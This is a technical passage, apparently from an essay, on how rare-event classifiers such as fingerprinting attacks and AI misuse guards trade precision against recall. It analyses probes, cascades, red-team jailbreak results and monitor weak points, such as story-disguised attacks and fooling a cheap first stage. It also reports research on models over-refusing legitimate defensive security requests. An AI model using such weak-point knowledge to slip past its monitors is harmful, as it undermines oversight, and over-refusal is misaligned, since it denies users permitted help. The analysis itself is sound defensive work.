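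Recall can therefore only fall, and the rule is worth using only if it removes a larger share of the false positives than of the true ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 sensitive visits and raises 900 false alarms, so that 9% of its flags are correct. If the rule keeps 40% of the correct flags and 4% of the false ones, 36 of each remain. Precision rises to 50%, and recall falls from 0.9 to 0.36. Leaving wrong positives aside, the rule multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by

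share of true positives kept / share of false positives kept

which is 10 in this example. The factor doesn't depend on r, but the rarer the misuse, the larger the factor the provider needs.

Machine-learning researchers call the general idea selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which cites work on it from as early as 1957, describes systems that withhold a doubtful decision and pass the case to a human expert or a more powerful model. Wang's rules instead count a rejected flag as an ordinary harmless visit, without further review, so they miss any sensitive visit they reject by mistake.

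Wang recorded the test data through Tor between February and April 2019, on one machine at a university. The monitored pages were the top 100 in Alexa's popularity ranking, and the next 80,000 represented the rest of the web. Politically sensitive pages would have been more realistic targets, but many disappear within a few years, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. For each attack, Wang looked for the settings that gave the highest precision with a recall of at least 0.2.

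### Comparing the winner with its rivals

A fingerprinting classifier gives every page a match score for a visit and picks the page with the highest score. Ha-kFP, Wang's label for the k-fingerprinting attack, gets its scores from 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts the visit into a group of similar training visits and divides one point among the pages according to their share of that group. These points add up to a score out of 1,000 for each page and another for the class of all other pages.

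The confidence rule checks how close the runners-up come to the winner:

1. Scale the scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.
2. Average the scaled scores of the K classes ranked just below the winner.
3. Reject the flag if this average is above a chosen limit.

The best settings for Ha-kFP were K = 3 and a limit of 0.08. The table applies them to two invented visits in which the lowest score is 0.

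| | Winner's score | Runners-up | Runners-up after scaling | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit A | 620 | 40, 30, 20 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.05 | Keep the flag |
| Visit B | 210 | 150, 60, 30 | 0.71, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.38 | Reject the flag |

Without the rule, the attack would flag both visits. The limit is strict because even one rival with a quarter of the winner's score exceeds it.

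The rule raised Ha-kFP's precision at r = 1,000 from 0.024 to at least 0.86. The published precision figures imply that the attack raised about 2,900 false positives in the 80,000 visits to other pages without the rule, and none with it. Recall fell from about 0.9 to 0.38, so the rule also discarded more than half of the correct flags. At r = 2,000, precision was at least 0.78.

The loss of recall was very uneven. In one test, Wang replaced four of the monitored pages with simulated users who kept scrolling through Reddit or clicking links on Wikipedia, at a faster or slower pace. Overall precision at r = 1,000 stayed above 0.85, but recall for these four classes collapsed:

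| Simulated user | Recall without the rule | Recall with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling, fast | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Scrolling, slow | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Clicking links, fast | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Clicking links, slow | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The unmodified attack recognised link-clickers about as well as everyone else, but the confidence rule then discarded nearly all of its flags on link-clickers. A detector with an average recall of 0.38 can still almost never catch some kinds of behaviour. A misuse detector with a strict threshold could have the same problem with misusers whose requests vary a lot, and its operator would notice only by measuring recall separately for each kind of misuse.

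The rule helped little in the three of the six attacks that use support vector machines (SVMs). At r = 1,000, Pa-SVM rose from 0.022 to 0.031 and Pa-CUMUL from 0.047 to 0.076. Wang suspected that the SVM score contains too little information about confidence, and the way the attacks calculate it supports this. An SVM separates two classes, so an attack with 101 classes trains one SVM for every pair, and a page's score is the number of other classes it beats. If the results are consistent, the winner beats 100 classes and the next three beat 99, 98 and 97. The average of the three runners-up after scaling is then 0.98 for every visit, however narrowly the winner won, because counting wins leaves out the margins that the rule needs.

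The best settings also differ between classifiers and between data sets. On the older recordings in the 2018 paper, Wang got the best result for Ha-kFP with K = 2 and a limit of 0.11. These settings gave a recall of 0.318, no false positives in 50,000 visits and a precision of at least 0.78 at r = 1,000. For Wa-kNN, the best limit was 0.88. With K = 3, lowering the Wa-kNN limit from 1 (where the rule is off) to 0.83 raised precision at r = 10 from 0.31 to 0.87. Limits below 0.83 reduced recall to less than 0.2.

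Ha-kFP improved greatly on both sets of recordings, but Bi-XCor did so only on the older set. There, the rule cut Bi-XCor's FPR from 89% to 0.14% and raised its precision at r = 1,000 to 0.13, but on the newer recordings that precision reached only 0.004. A provider that finds a good rejection rule on one month's traffic should therefore test it on the next month's before relying on it.

### Too far from one page or too close to another

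A weakness of scaling the scores is that the highest-scoring class always gets a 1, even if its original score was low. If Ha-kFP gave one page 100 points and each of the other 100 classes 9 points, the others would all get 0 after scaling and the flag would pass. A page unlike anything in the training data might produce such scores.

Wang's distance rules could catch a case like this, because they measure how much the traffic of a visit differs from earlier visits to the same page. There are two of them:

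- The too-far rule rejects a flag if the visit is much further from the page the classifier named than visits to that page usually are from each other.
- The too-close rule rejects a flag if the visit is closer to some other page than to the one the classifier named.

Suppose two visits to page A typically differ by 10 units. The classifier assigns a new visit to page A, although it is 9 units from page A and 7 from page B. The too-close rule rejects the flag because page B is nearer. Wang sets the too-far rule's limit as a multiple of the typical distance, so the rule would accept the flag at a multiple of 1 (10 units) and reject it at 0.84 (8.4 units).

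The best limits were slightly below 1, and the best in the case Wang plotted was 0.84. A limit below 1 rejects even a genuine visit at the usual distance from the page's other visits, so it must discard many correct flags. Wang doesn't give the recall for the distance rules, except that it had to stay above 0.2.

Five of the six attacks included a distance measure, and Wang tried each measure with every attack. The table shows the best precision at r = 1,000.

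| Attack | No rule | Confidence | Too close | Too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-XCor | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Pa-SVM | 0.022 | 0.031 | at least 0.18 | at least 0.21 |
| Ca-OSAD | 0.03 | 0.06 | at least 0.08 | at least 0.14 |
| Wa-kNN | 0.032 | at least 0.40 | at least 0.21 | at least 0.30 |
| Ha-kFP | 0.024 | at least 0.86 | at least 0.59 | at least 0.39 |
| Pa-CUMUL | 0.047 | 0.076 | at least 0.33 | at least 0.27 |

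The two distance columns come from a smaller data set, with 100 visits to each monitored page and 10,000 other pages. With a recall of 0.38, even a test with no false positives on 10,000 pages could show a precision of only about 0.5. The test was therefore too small to tell whether the distance rules work as well for Ha-kFP as the confidence rule does.

For the SVM attacks the distance rules were clearly better, and at r = 20 they raised Pa-SVM from 0.51 to 0.92. The most useful distances always came from Bi-XCor or Wa-kNN. Bi-XCor is the least precise of the six attacks, but Wang concluded that its comparison of packet timings and lengths captures information that later attacks had neglected. A distance borrowed from another attack adds a measurement that the classifier has not already made, which a confidence rule cannot do. Wang noted in 2018 that the too-close rule with a borrowed distance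 is much like running a second classifier and rejecting the flag if the two disagree. This similarity suggested trying whole ensembles.

Wang did not apply any of these rules to Deep Fingerprinting, arguing that they do not suit a neural network. A simpler rule, a threshold on the network's output, does suit one, and the paper that introduced Deep Fingerprinting had already varied that threshold. Most misuse classifiers are also neural networks, and providers usually control them in the same way, by requiring a higher score before accepting a flag.

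### One topic in encrypted chatbot traffic

Eavesdroppers can also fingerprint conversations with a chatbot. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces while the model is still generating it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether size and timing are enough to recognise questions about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 chatbot models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora.

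For each model, they then projected the best classifier's precision if there were 10,000 unrelated questions for every one about money laundering. They used thresholds that caught between 5% and 50% of the money laundering questions. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (run by OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
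| Llama 4 Scout (run by Groq) | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, and for eight of those it was still 100% at 50% recall. At these recall levels, an eavesdropper would miss at least half of the target conversations but would seem to raise no false alarms.

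The test was far too small to show that. Four models have a precision of exactly 10.5% at 50% recall, which would result from a single false positive in about 2,340 unrelated questions. Since 2,340 is a fifth of the 11,716, it is probably the size of the test set. A precision of 100% would then mean no false positives in that set. By the rule of three, the FPR could still be as high as 0.13%, and precision at 20% recall as low as 1.5%. To show that half the flags are correct at 20% recall, the test would need about 150,000 unrelated questions with no false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or call the figures extrapolations and recommend interpreting them conservatively.

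A good score on an ordinary test doesn't show that a classifier can detect rare events with few false alarms. The classifier for Llama 4 Scout scored 97.6% on a standard summary of precision and recall across all thresholds, in a test where target questions were common. If target questions were rare, almost none of its flags would be correct at 50% recall.

McDonald and Bar Or also chose their background questions at random, on subjects such as rainbows and coding courses. The answer to a question about whether tax evasion is illegal would probably resemble an answer about money laundering much more than those background answers do, and the classifier might flag it with high confidence. Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, changed how they send answers before the paper appeared, for example by adding random padding, so the figures describe unprotected traffic. *A Large-Scale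 Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extended this kind of test to the traffic of AI agents that work together.

### When harmless pages look like monitored ones

Wang tested the confidence rule against lookalikes, using the Wikipedia articles on which Ha-kFP had done badly. The monitored articles covered ten politically or culturally sensitive topics. A program collected the background pages by following random links from Wikipedia's main page and a few other starting points, as a curious reader might.

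| | Recall | Precision at r = 20 | Precision at r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha-kFP | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Ha-kFP with the confidence rule | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.008 |

The rule discarded about three-fifths of the correct flags, much as it did on the main data set. It had also removed every false positive there, but the precision figures imply that here it only reduced the FPR from about 25% to about 2.5%. For half of the flags to be correct at r = 1,000 with a recall of 0.2, the FPR would have to be 0.02%, more than a hundred times lower. Recall was already at Wang's minimum, so a stricter limit would have pushed it too low.

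Wikipedia articles produce similar traffic. On the main data set, a visit to a monitored page and a visit to another page differed by 4,260 cells on average, which is about the size of a whole page. On Wikipedia the average difference was 810 cells, less than half the size of a page. When a harmless article loads almost exactly like a monitored one, the classifier gives the monitored article a high score and no other class a similar score, so a rule that rejects low-confidence alarms doesn't remove the false alarm.

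*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists five reasons why rejecting uncertain cases falls short of the ideal, two of which matter most here. One is ranking error, where the classifier scores some wrong answers above right ones, although a better classifier could avoid this with the same data. The other is Bayes noise, where the data do not contain the answer, so no classifier can do better without more information. In the extreme case, harmful and harmless items have the same distribution of scores. Raising the threshold then removes the same share of both, so precision does not change.

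### Equally confident about attackers and defenders

Requests for help with computer security come close to this extreme. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American college teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The defenders have to ask how an attacker's tools work, using the same words an attacker would. The study found that language models systematically refuse such requests when they contain security terms.

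Experts also need more than a request's wording to classify it. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups of 50 each. They had to discuss borderline cases because the right label often depended on whether the user had permission to test the system and how much practical detail the request asked for. A request counted as ambiguous if it did not fully specify its target, authorisation or purpose.

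Raising the confidence threshold can leave most false alarms in place. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, used a small language model to look for hidden instructions to AI reviewers in legal contracts. Accepting only flags with at least 95% confidence cut the model's false-alarm rate on a harmless instruction from 80% to 65%, but also reduced recall from 90% to 84%. A check by a stronger model eliminated these false alarms without lowering recall, so the text contained enough information to tell the instructions apart.

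Classifiers that react to single words are especially likely to be confidently wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, which are language models that label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Each guard received a prompt a little at a time, and its score was recorded along the way. Several guards jumped from low confidence to near certainty as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, regardless of the rest of the prompt. One popular guard, WildGuard, flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

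Lek and colleagues built a guard that hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. It picks the label that gives the better reconstruction. This guard flagged 12% of the harmless prompts, and it was wrong while more than 90% confident less often than the other leading guards. Its recall depends on the threshold, but at the standard threshold it had the best average balance of precision and recall on six test sets.

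Its scores are also better calibrated, so a score of 90% is right closer to 90% of the time. Calibration helps people interpret a score, but it doesn't improve precision if the scores stay in the same order. If a provider relabelled every score of 99% as 60% and moved the threshold to match, the detector would flag exactly the same requests.

Even a well-calibrated score refers to a particular mix of traffic. The guard by Lek and colleagues converts its measurements into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A score of 99.9% then means that the text is 999 times as likely if it is unsafe as if it is safe. To get the probability in real traffic, the provider has to divide those odds by r:

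| Score when half the texts are unsafe | Probability at r = 1,000 | Probability at r = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 99% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 50% |

At r = 100,000, a 99% confidence threshold would therefore accept flags that are wrong 999 times in 1,000. To accept only flags with at least a 50% chance of being misuse, the provider would need to distinguish scores of 99.999% from scores of 99.99%. Guards that react strongly to single phrases are unlikely to be that accurate.

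### How Google chose its threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. Flagging one percentage point more of ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as missing ten points more of attacks, or flagging 25 points more of hard negatives.

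They chose these weights because attacks are very rare (the paper says "true negatives", apparently by mistake) and because they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, though they accepted occasionally flagging a harmless security question. If all false alarms are equally bad, the weights of 50 and 2 would suit a service where hard negatives make up about 4% of harmless traffic. A company whose customers are mostly security professionals would need very different weights.

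The weights also imply how much more harm a missed attack does than a false alarm. Minimising this average means flagging a prompt when its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts. Under the cost rule, that threshold is right at r = 100,000 if a missed attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, and at r = 10 million if it does a million times as much. A provider that uses such weights should check that it would defend the implied ratio.

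The data used to set the threshold contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but no hard negatives. The weight of 2 therefore affected how Kramár and colleagues scored the finished probes but not how they set the threshold. This may partly explain why the selected probe flagged security hard negatives much more often than ordinary prompts.

An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1. Kramár and colleagues raised it to 5 because the probes missed too much, but they published both sets of results. The table compares them for the selected type of probe.

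| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Security hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

(The difference isn't purely a matter of the threshold. The weights also influenced which of 100 trained copies of the probe the researchers picked.)

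With the lower weight on misses, the probe flagged less than a third as many ordinary prompts. Its recall on short attacks fell modestly, from 91% to 83%, but its recall on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story fell from 58% to 30%. Providers probably most want to catch attackers who disguise their requests this way.

If short attacks are the only misuse and ordinary prompts the only harmless traffic, the stricter setting raises precision from 12% to 28% at r = 1,000 and from 0.13% to 0.4% at r = 100,000. To reach 50% precision at r = 100,000 with a recall of 83%, the probe's FPR would have to fall from 0.21% to 0.0008%, a factor of about 250. Wang's confidence rule improved the odds for Ha-kFP by at least that much, but most of the unmonitored web pages in that test looked nothing like the monitored ones.

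## Requiring a second opinion with ensembles and cascades

A confidence rule uses the classifier's existing scores, so it can't remove a false alarm that has a high confidence score. A second classifier can, as long as it makes different mistakes. An ensemble runs several classifiers on the same item and combines their outputs. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every item and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more.

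### Flags that every classifier accepts

Wang expected classifiers to disagree mainly about doubtful visits, and tested a rule that keeps a flag only if every classifier in the ensemble names the same monitored page. Wang used five of the six older attacks, leaving out Ca-OSAD because it would have needed about 300,000 hours of processor time on the full data set. Wang trained the five separately on the same recordings and tried all 31 combinations. The table shows the best combination of each size at r = 1,000, and how much each increase in size improved the odds that a flag was correct.

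| Classifiers | Best combination | Precision | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wa-kNN | 0.031 | |
| 2 | Wa-kNN and Ha-kFP | at least 0.399 | × 21 |
| 3 | Wa-kNN, Ha-kFP and Pa-SVM | at least 0.703 | × 3.6 |
| 4 | All except Pa-SVM | at least 0.845 | × 2.3 |
| 5 | All five | at least 0.823 | × 0.85 |

Adding a second classifier helped by far the most, and adding more after that helped less. Wa-kNN and Ha-kFP were each right at most about 3% of the time on their own, but when they agreed they were right at least 40% of the time.

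Adding the fifth classifier, Pa-SVM, made the result worse. According to Wang, it was too cautious and rejected many correct flags without helping to reject incorrect ones. It had been useful in the group of three, presumably because there were still false positives to remove. Wang's method would give the scores of 0.845 and 0.823 to ensembles that raised no false positives in 80,000 visits and had recalls of about 0.34 and 0.29. If that is what happened, Pa-SVM had no false positives left to remove. The lower limit on precision would then have fallen because there were fewer correct flags to set against the same worst-case number of false ones, and the true precision may not have fallen.

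Wang also tried giving the classifiers different weights and accepting a flag without a unanimous vote. An exhaustive search for the best settings found no such scheme that beat unanimity. This is partly because Wang wanted the highest precision with a recall of at least 0.2. Suppose three classifiers each have a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and make their mistakes independently. If two votes out of three are enough, recall rises to 97% and the FPR falls to 0.03%. If all three must agree, recall falls to 73% and the FPR to 0.0001%. At r = 1,000, precision is 8% for one classifier, 77% with two votes and 99.9% with three. A provider unwilling to lose a quarter of its correct flags might well choose two votes.

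The ensemble is less impressive as a model for misuse detection for two reasons. First, running four classifiers gained nothing over running one with a good rejection rule, since Ha-kFP with the confidence rule reached at least 0.86 by itself. Second, Wang's classifiers had to name the same page out of 100, so when two of them mistook a harmless visit for different monitored pages, their disagreement removed the false alarm. Misuse detectors that answer only yes or no don't have this extra check.

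### How often two classifiers make the same mistake

The rate at which two classifiers both raise a false alarm on the same input is the product of their false positive rates only if their mistakes are independent.

Suppose both classifiers have an FPR of a. For a random benign item, let X be 1 if the first classifier flags it and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for the second. The probability that both flag the item is the average of X × Y. This equals the product of the two averages, a², plus the covariance of X and Y. The covariance is their correlation, c, times their variance, a(1 − a). So

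probability that both flag a benign item = a² + c × a(1 − a)

Replacing a with each classifier's recall in the same formula gives the recall of the pair. The table assumes that each classifier has an FPR of 1% and a recall of 90%, and that c is the same for benign items and misuse.

| | FPR | Recall | Precision at r = 1,000 | Precision at r = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.09% |
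| Both agree, c = 0 | 0.01% | 81% | 89% | 7.5% |
| Both agree, c = 0.1 | 0.11% | 82% | 43% | 0.7% |
| Both agree, c = 0.3 | 0.31% | 84% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Both agree, c = 1 | 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.09% |

Even a weak correlation eliminates most of the benefit. Dividing the formula by a gives the share of the first classifier's false alarms that the second repeats, a + c(1 − a), which is roughly c when a is small. With a correlation of 0.3, a second opinion therefore removes at most 70% of the false alarms, however low the two FPRs are. Two classifiers with an FPR of 0.1% each would need a correlation below 0.008 to reach the combined FPR of 0.0009% required at r = 100,000.

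Hard negatives can produce a much higher correlation than that. Suppose they make up 1% of benign messages, and each classifier flags half of them and 0.1% of the rest, with independent errors within each group. Each classifier has an overall FPR of about 0.6%, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.0036%. But a quarter of the hard negatives are flagged by both classifiers, so the pair's true FPR is 0.25%, about 70 times higher. The correlation is 0.41, entirely because both classifiers make more mistakes on the same kind of message.

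A third classifier like this would halve the false alarms again. With 90% recall, it would also discard a tenth of the correct flags, so the odds that a flag is correct would improve by a factor of only 1.8.

A provider can measure the correlation by running both classifiers on the same benign items and counting how many both flag. This test must be as large as one for a single detector with the same low FPR, and it must include many hard negatives.

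### More precision or more recall

Requiring both classifiers to agree before flagging lowers both the FPR and recall. The provider can instead average the two scores and choose a new threshold for the average that favors either a lower FPR or higher recall.

Suppose the scores of benign items and of misuse each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the two classifiers' scores have a correlation of c = 0.3 within each group. Averaging the two scores cancels some of the random variation, so the gap between the groups, relative to their spread, grows by a factor of √(2 / (1 + c)), or 1.24.

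| | Recall | FPR | Precision at r = 1,000 | Precision at r = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90% | 0.1% | 47% | 0.9% |
| Average, with the same FPR | 99% | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| Average, with the same recall | 90% | 0.0017% | 98% | 34% |

The last two rows are the same ensemble at different thresholds. With the FPR fixed, it misses a tenth as much misuse, but precision hardly changes because recall can't rise above 100%. With recall fixed, the FPR falls by a factor of nearly 60. In practice the gain would be smaller, because hard negatives give both classifiers more high scores than a bell curve predicts.

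A company that compares ensembles at a fixed refusal rate therefore measures how much more misuse they catch. It would have to compare them at a fixed recall to measure how many false alarms they avoid.

### Anthropic's probe and external classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* makes its comparisons at a fixed refusal rate. It starts with a classifier that reads each reply together with the request. This classifier was harder to evade than the separate input and output classifiers it replaced, but it took 50% more compute to run.

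Anthropic first cut this cost with a cascade of two language models. The first, about a third the size of the second, processed all traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. The second was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier. Together with other efficiency gains, the cascade made the system 5.4 times cheaper, but the first model still accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost.

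A probe on the main model's activations needs very little compute compared with a separate classifier. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

The researchers tested such a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the safeguards. The training data included no exchanges from these people. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. The probe alone stopped more attacks than the smaller language model and almost as many as the Haiku classifier. Averaging the probe's score with Haiku's worked better than either alone. Averaging the scores of the two language models took more compute and helped less.

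To find out why, the researchers ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. Haiku's ranking was less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller language model's. All three were trained on the same kind of examples, but the probe takes the main model's internal activations as input, while the other two take the text.

Because these exchanges were all attempted attacks, the lower correlation helps explain why the ensemble misses fewer attacks, but it doesn't show that the probe and Haiku raise different false alarms. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the scores on benign traffic. They did find that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

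The production version protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe follows every exchange as the model writes, smoothing its score over neighbouring tokens, and calls in the Haiku classifier when the score passes a threshold. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so a score of zero means an estimated 50% chance of harm. If the final threshold were zero, a probe score of 2 (88% likely to be harmful) and a classifier score of −1 (27%) would give a weighted average of 0.65, and the system would refuse. Under a unanimity rule, the exchange would have continued because the classifier score was below zero. With a classifier score of −3 (5%), the weighted average would be −0.25 and the exchange would continue.

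In the month-long shadow deployment, which ran through December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Per million queries, about 55,000 were escalated and 500 would have been refused, so the second stage upheld only about 0.9% of escalations. On its own, the probe would need a far stricter threshold to keep refusals tolerable, and would miss more attacks.

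Screening also makes misuse less rare in the traffic that the second stage sees. If 1 query in 100,000 is misuse and the probe escalates 95% of it, the 55,000 escalated queries contain 9.5 cases, or 1 in 5,800. In general, screening multiplies the base rate by

recall of the first stage / share of traffic escalated

which is about 17 here. The second stage doesn't become 17 times more precise, because the harmless queries that reach it are the ones that most resemble misuse. Its FPR on ordinary traffic would be a misleadingly low estimate of its FPR on these.

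The table compares the four systems Anthropic tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
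| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with the probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system costs about an eighth as much as the cascade of language models and less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier.

The production system, which uses the ensemble, refused about 40% more traffic than the cascade of language models, although Anthropic measured the systems at different times and the traffic may have changed. The paper emphasises the drop from 0.38%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's first published system. Most of that drop came before the probe, since the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

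The evidence on attacks is weaker than it looks in the table because the counts are small. Testers attacked the production system for an estimated 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000, and found no attack that worked on all eight questions. But if the system were as vulnerable as the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of language models, they would find one or none nearly half the time.

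### Screening that makes a strong classifier better

Adding a weak first stage can sometimes improve accuracy as well as save compute. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested various classifiers that use little compute as a first stage before the strongest classifier. The cascade flagged a prompt only if both stages flagged it, rather than averaging their scores. At some thresholds, it performed slightly better than the strongest classifier alone.

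They think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes. If the first stage has a lenient threshold, it passes almost all misuse on to the second. It also removes some harmless prompts that the second stage would have flagged by mistake. This is Wang's unanimity rule with one classifier set to flag prompts very readily, so it loses little recall.

Cunningham and colleagues measured performance at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a test with many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The benefit may not extend to the much lower rates that rare misuse requires. They also warn that the first stage could become the weak point, because an attacker who can reliably fool its lightweight classifier avoids the stronger one.

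The cost of a cascade is easy to estimate, because almost all traffic is harmless:

cost = cost of the first stage + share of harmless traffic escalated × cost of the second stage

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second stage and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the cascade uses 5.6% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. Reducing the probe's compute would hardly lower the total. Halving the share it escalates would roughly halve the total, but that requires a stricter threshold or a better probe.

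### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that accepts the probe's verdict when its score is extreme in either direction:

- Below the lower threshold, the request counts as harmless.
- Above the upper threshold, it counts as an attack.
- Between the two, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the request and decides.

To choose the thresholds, they imagined sending every request to Flash, then handed the requests with the most extreme scores back to the probe, starting where this added the least error. Handing requests back sometimes reduced the error, because the probe was right about some requests that Flash got wrong.

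The best version sent about 8% of requests to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. Its weighted error on the test data was lower than that of the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Sending more requests to Flash made the result worse. A cheaper setting also had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that it sent Flash at most about 2% of requests.

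The two classifiers missed different attacks. Flash missed 21% of attacks hidden in a story, and the probe missed 42%. Flash missed 8.7% of known jailbreaks, and the probe missed 2.4%.

The 95% error bars are wide and most overlap, so the cascade's lead may be partly luck. Kramár and colleagues also used the test results to choose the best share to defer, which they consider harmless because they tuned only one number. The weighted error combines false alarms with missed attacks, so it doesn't show which of the two the cascade reduced.

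When missed attacks had a weight of 5, using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro for the second opinion cost more than using Flash and produced a higher error at every level of spending. When the weight was 1, Pro alone had an error of 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. A provider that cares mainly about false alarms might therefore choose a different second stage from one that cares mainly about missed attacks.

Google's upper threshold saves some computation, but it leaves the false alarms with the highest probe scores unchecked. A provider could remove that threshold and send every suspected attack to the second stage. This would add little computation, since the probe flags less than 1% of ordinary prompts. However, the system would then miss attacks that the probe detects and Flash does not, unless it averaged the two models' scores, as Anthropic's system does.

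### Evidence from outside the traffic

Two classifiers that read the same message can both lack the information needed to classify it. Website fingerprinting offers an example of a second opinion based on different evidence.

*Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles* (Pulls and Dahlberg, 2020) gives the eavesdropper a second source of information, called a website oracle. It reveals whether anyone on the Tor network visited a particular site at a particular time, but not who. This information could come from places such as web server logs, the companies that translate site names into network addresses, and the automated auctions that sell advertising space each time a page loads.

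The eavesdropper consults the oracle only after the classifier flags a visit to a monitored site. If nobody on Tor visited that site at the time, the flag must be wrong. A false alarm remains only if another user visited the same site at almost the same moment.

How often that happens depends on the site's popularity. Pulls and Dahlberg assumed 140 million website visits a day over Tor, or about 160 in a tenth of a second, and spread them over sites according to measurements from 2018. On those assumptions, the chance of a coincidental visit within a tenth of a second is:

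| Popularity rank of the flagged site | Chance that somebody visits it |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 74% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 0.014% |

The oracle removes almost every false alarm for obscure sites but is nearly useless for the most popular ones. Visits to sensitive sites are rare, which makes a classifier's flags unreliable but also makes the oracle's confirmation informative.

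Pulls and Dahlberg simulated an oracle together with Deep Fingerprinting and ran the combination ten times on 100,000 visits to unmonitored sites. For monitored sites ranked around 10,000th, the FPR fell to about 1 in a million, from between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. With a recall of 0.8 and r = 100,000, that would raise precision to 89%, from between 0.8% and 7%. But 1 in a million is only about one false positive across all ten runs, so the true rate could be several times higher. At the upper Wilson limit, precision would still be about 58%.

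A poor oracle helps much less. Suppose it records only half of all visits and returns yes half the time when it has no record. It confirms 75% of correct flags (the half it recorded, plus half of the rest) and slightly more than 50% of false ones. Pulls and Dahlberg regard this as a significant advantage for a small loss of recall. But it improves the odds that a flag is correct by a factor of only about 1.5, which would make little difference at r = 1,000.

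Dahlberg and Pulls showed in *Timeless Timing Attacks and Preload Defenses in Tor's DNS Cache* that a good oracle is practical. When a Tor relay looks up a site's address, it keeps the answer for a while, and they found that anyone could check whether a relay had a particular address stored. They made no errors in 12 million repetitions, using only their own sites, and reported the flaw to Tor with suggested fixes. The Tor Project had already acknowledged in *New low cost traffic analysis attacks and mitigations* that oracles let an attacker rule out false positives with little effort, and was particularly worried about address lookups and advertising auctions.

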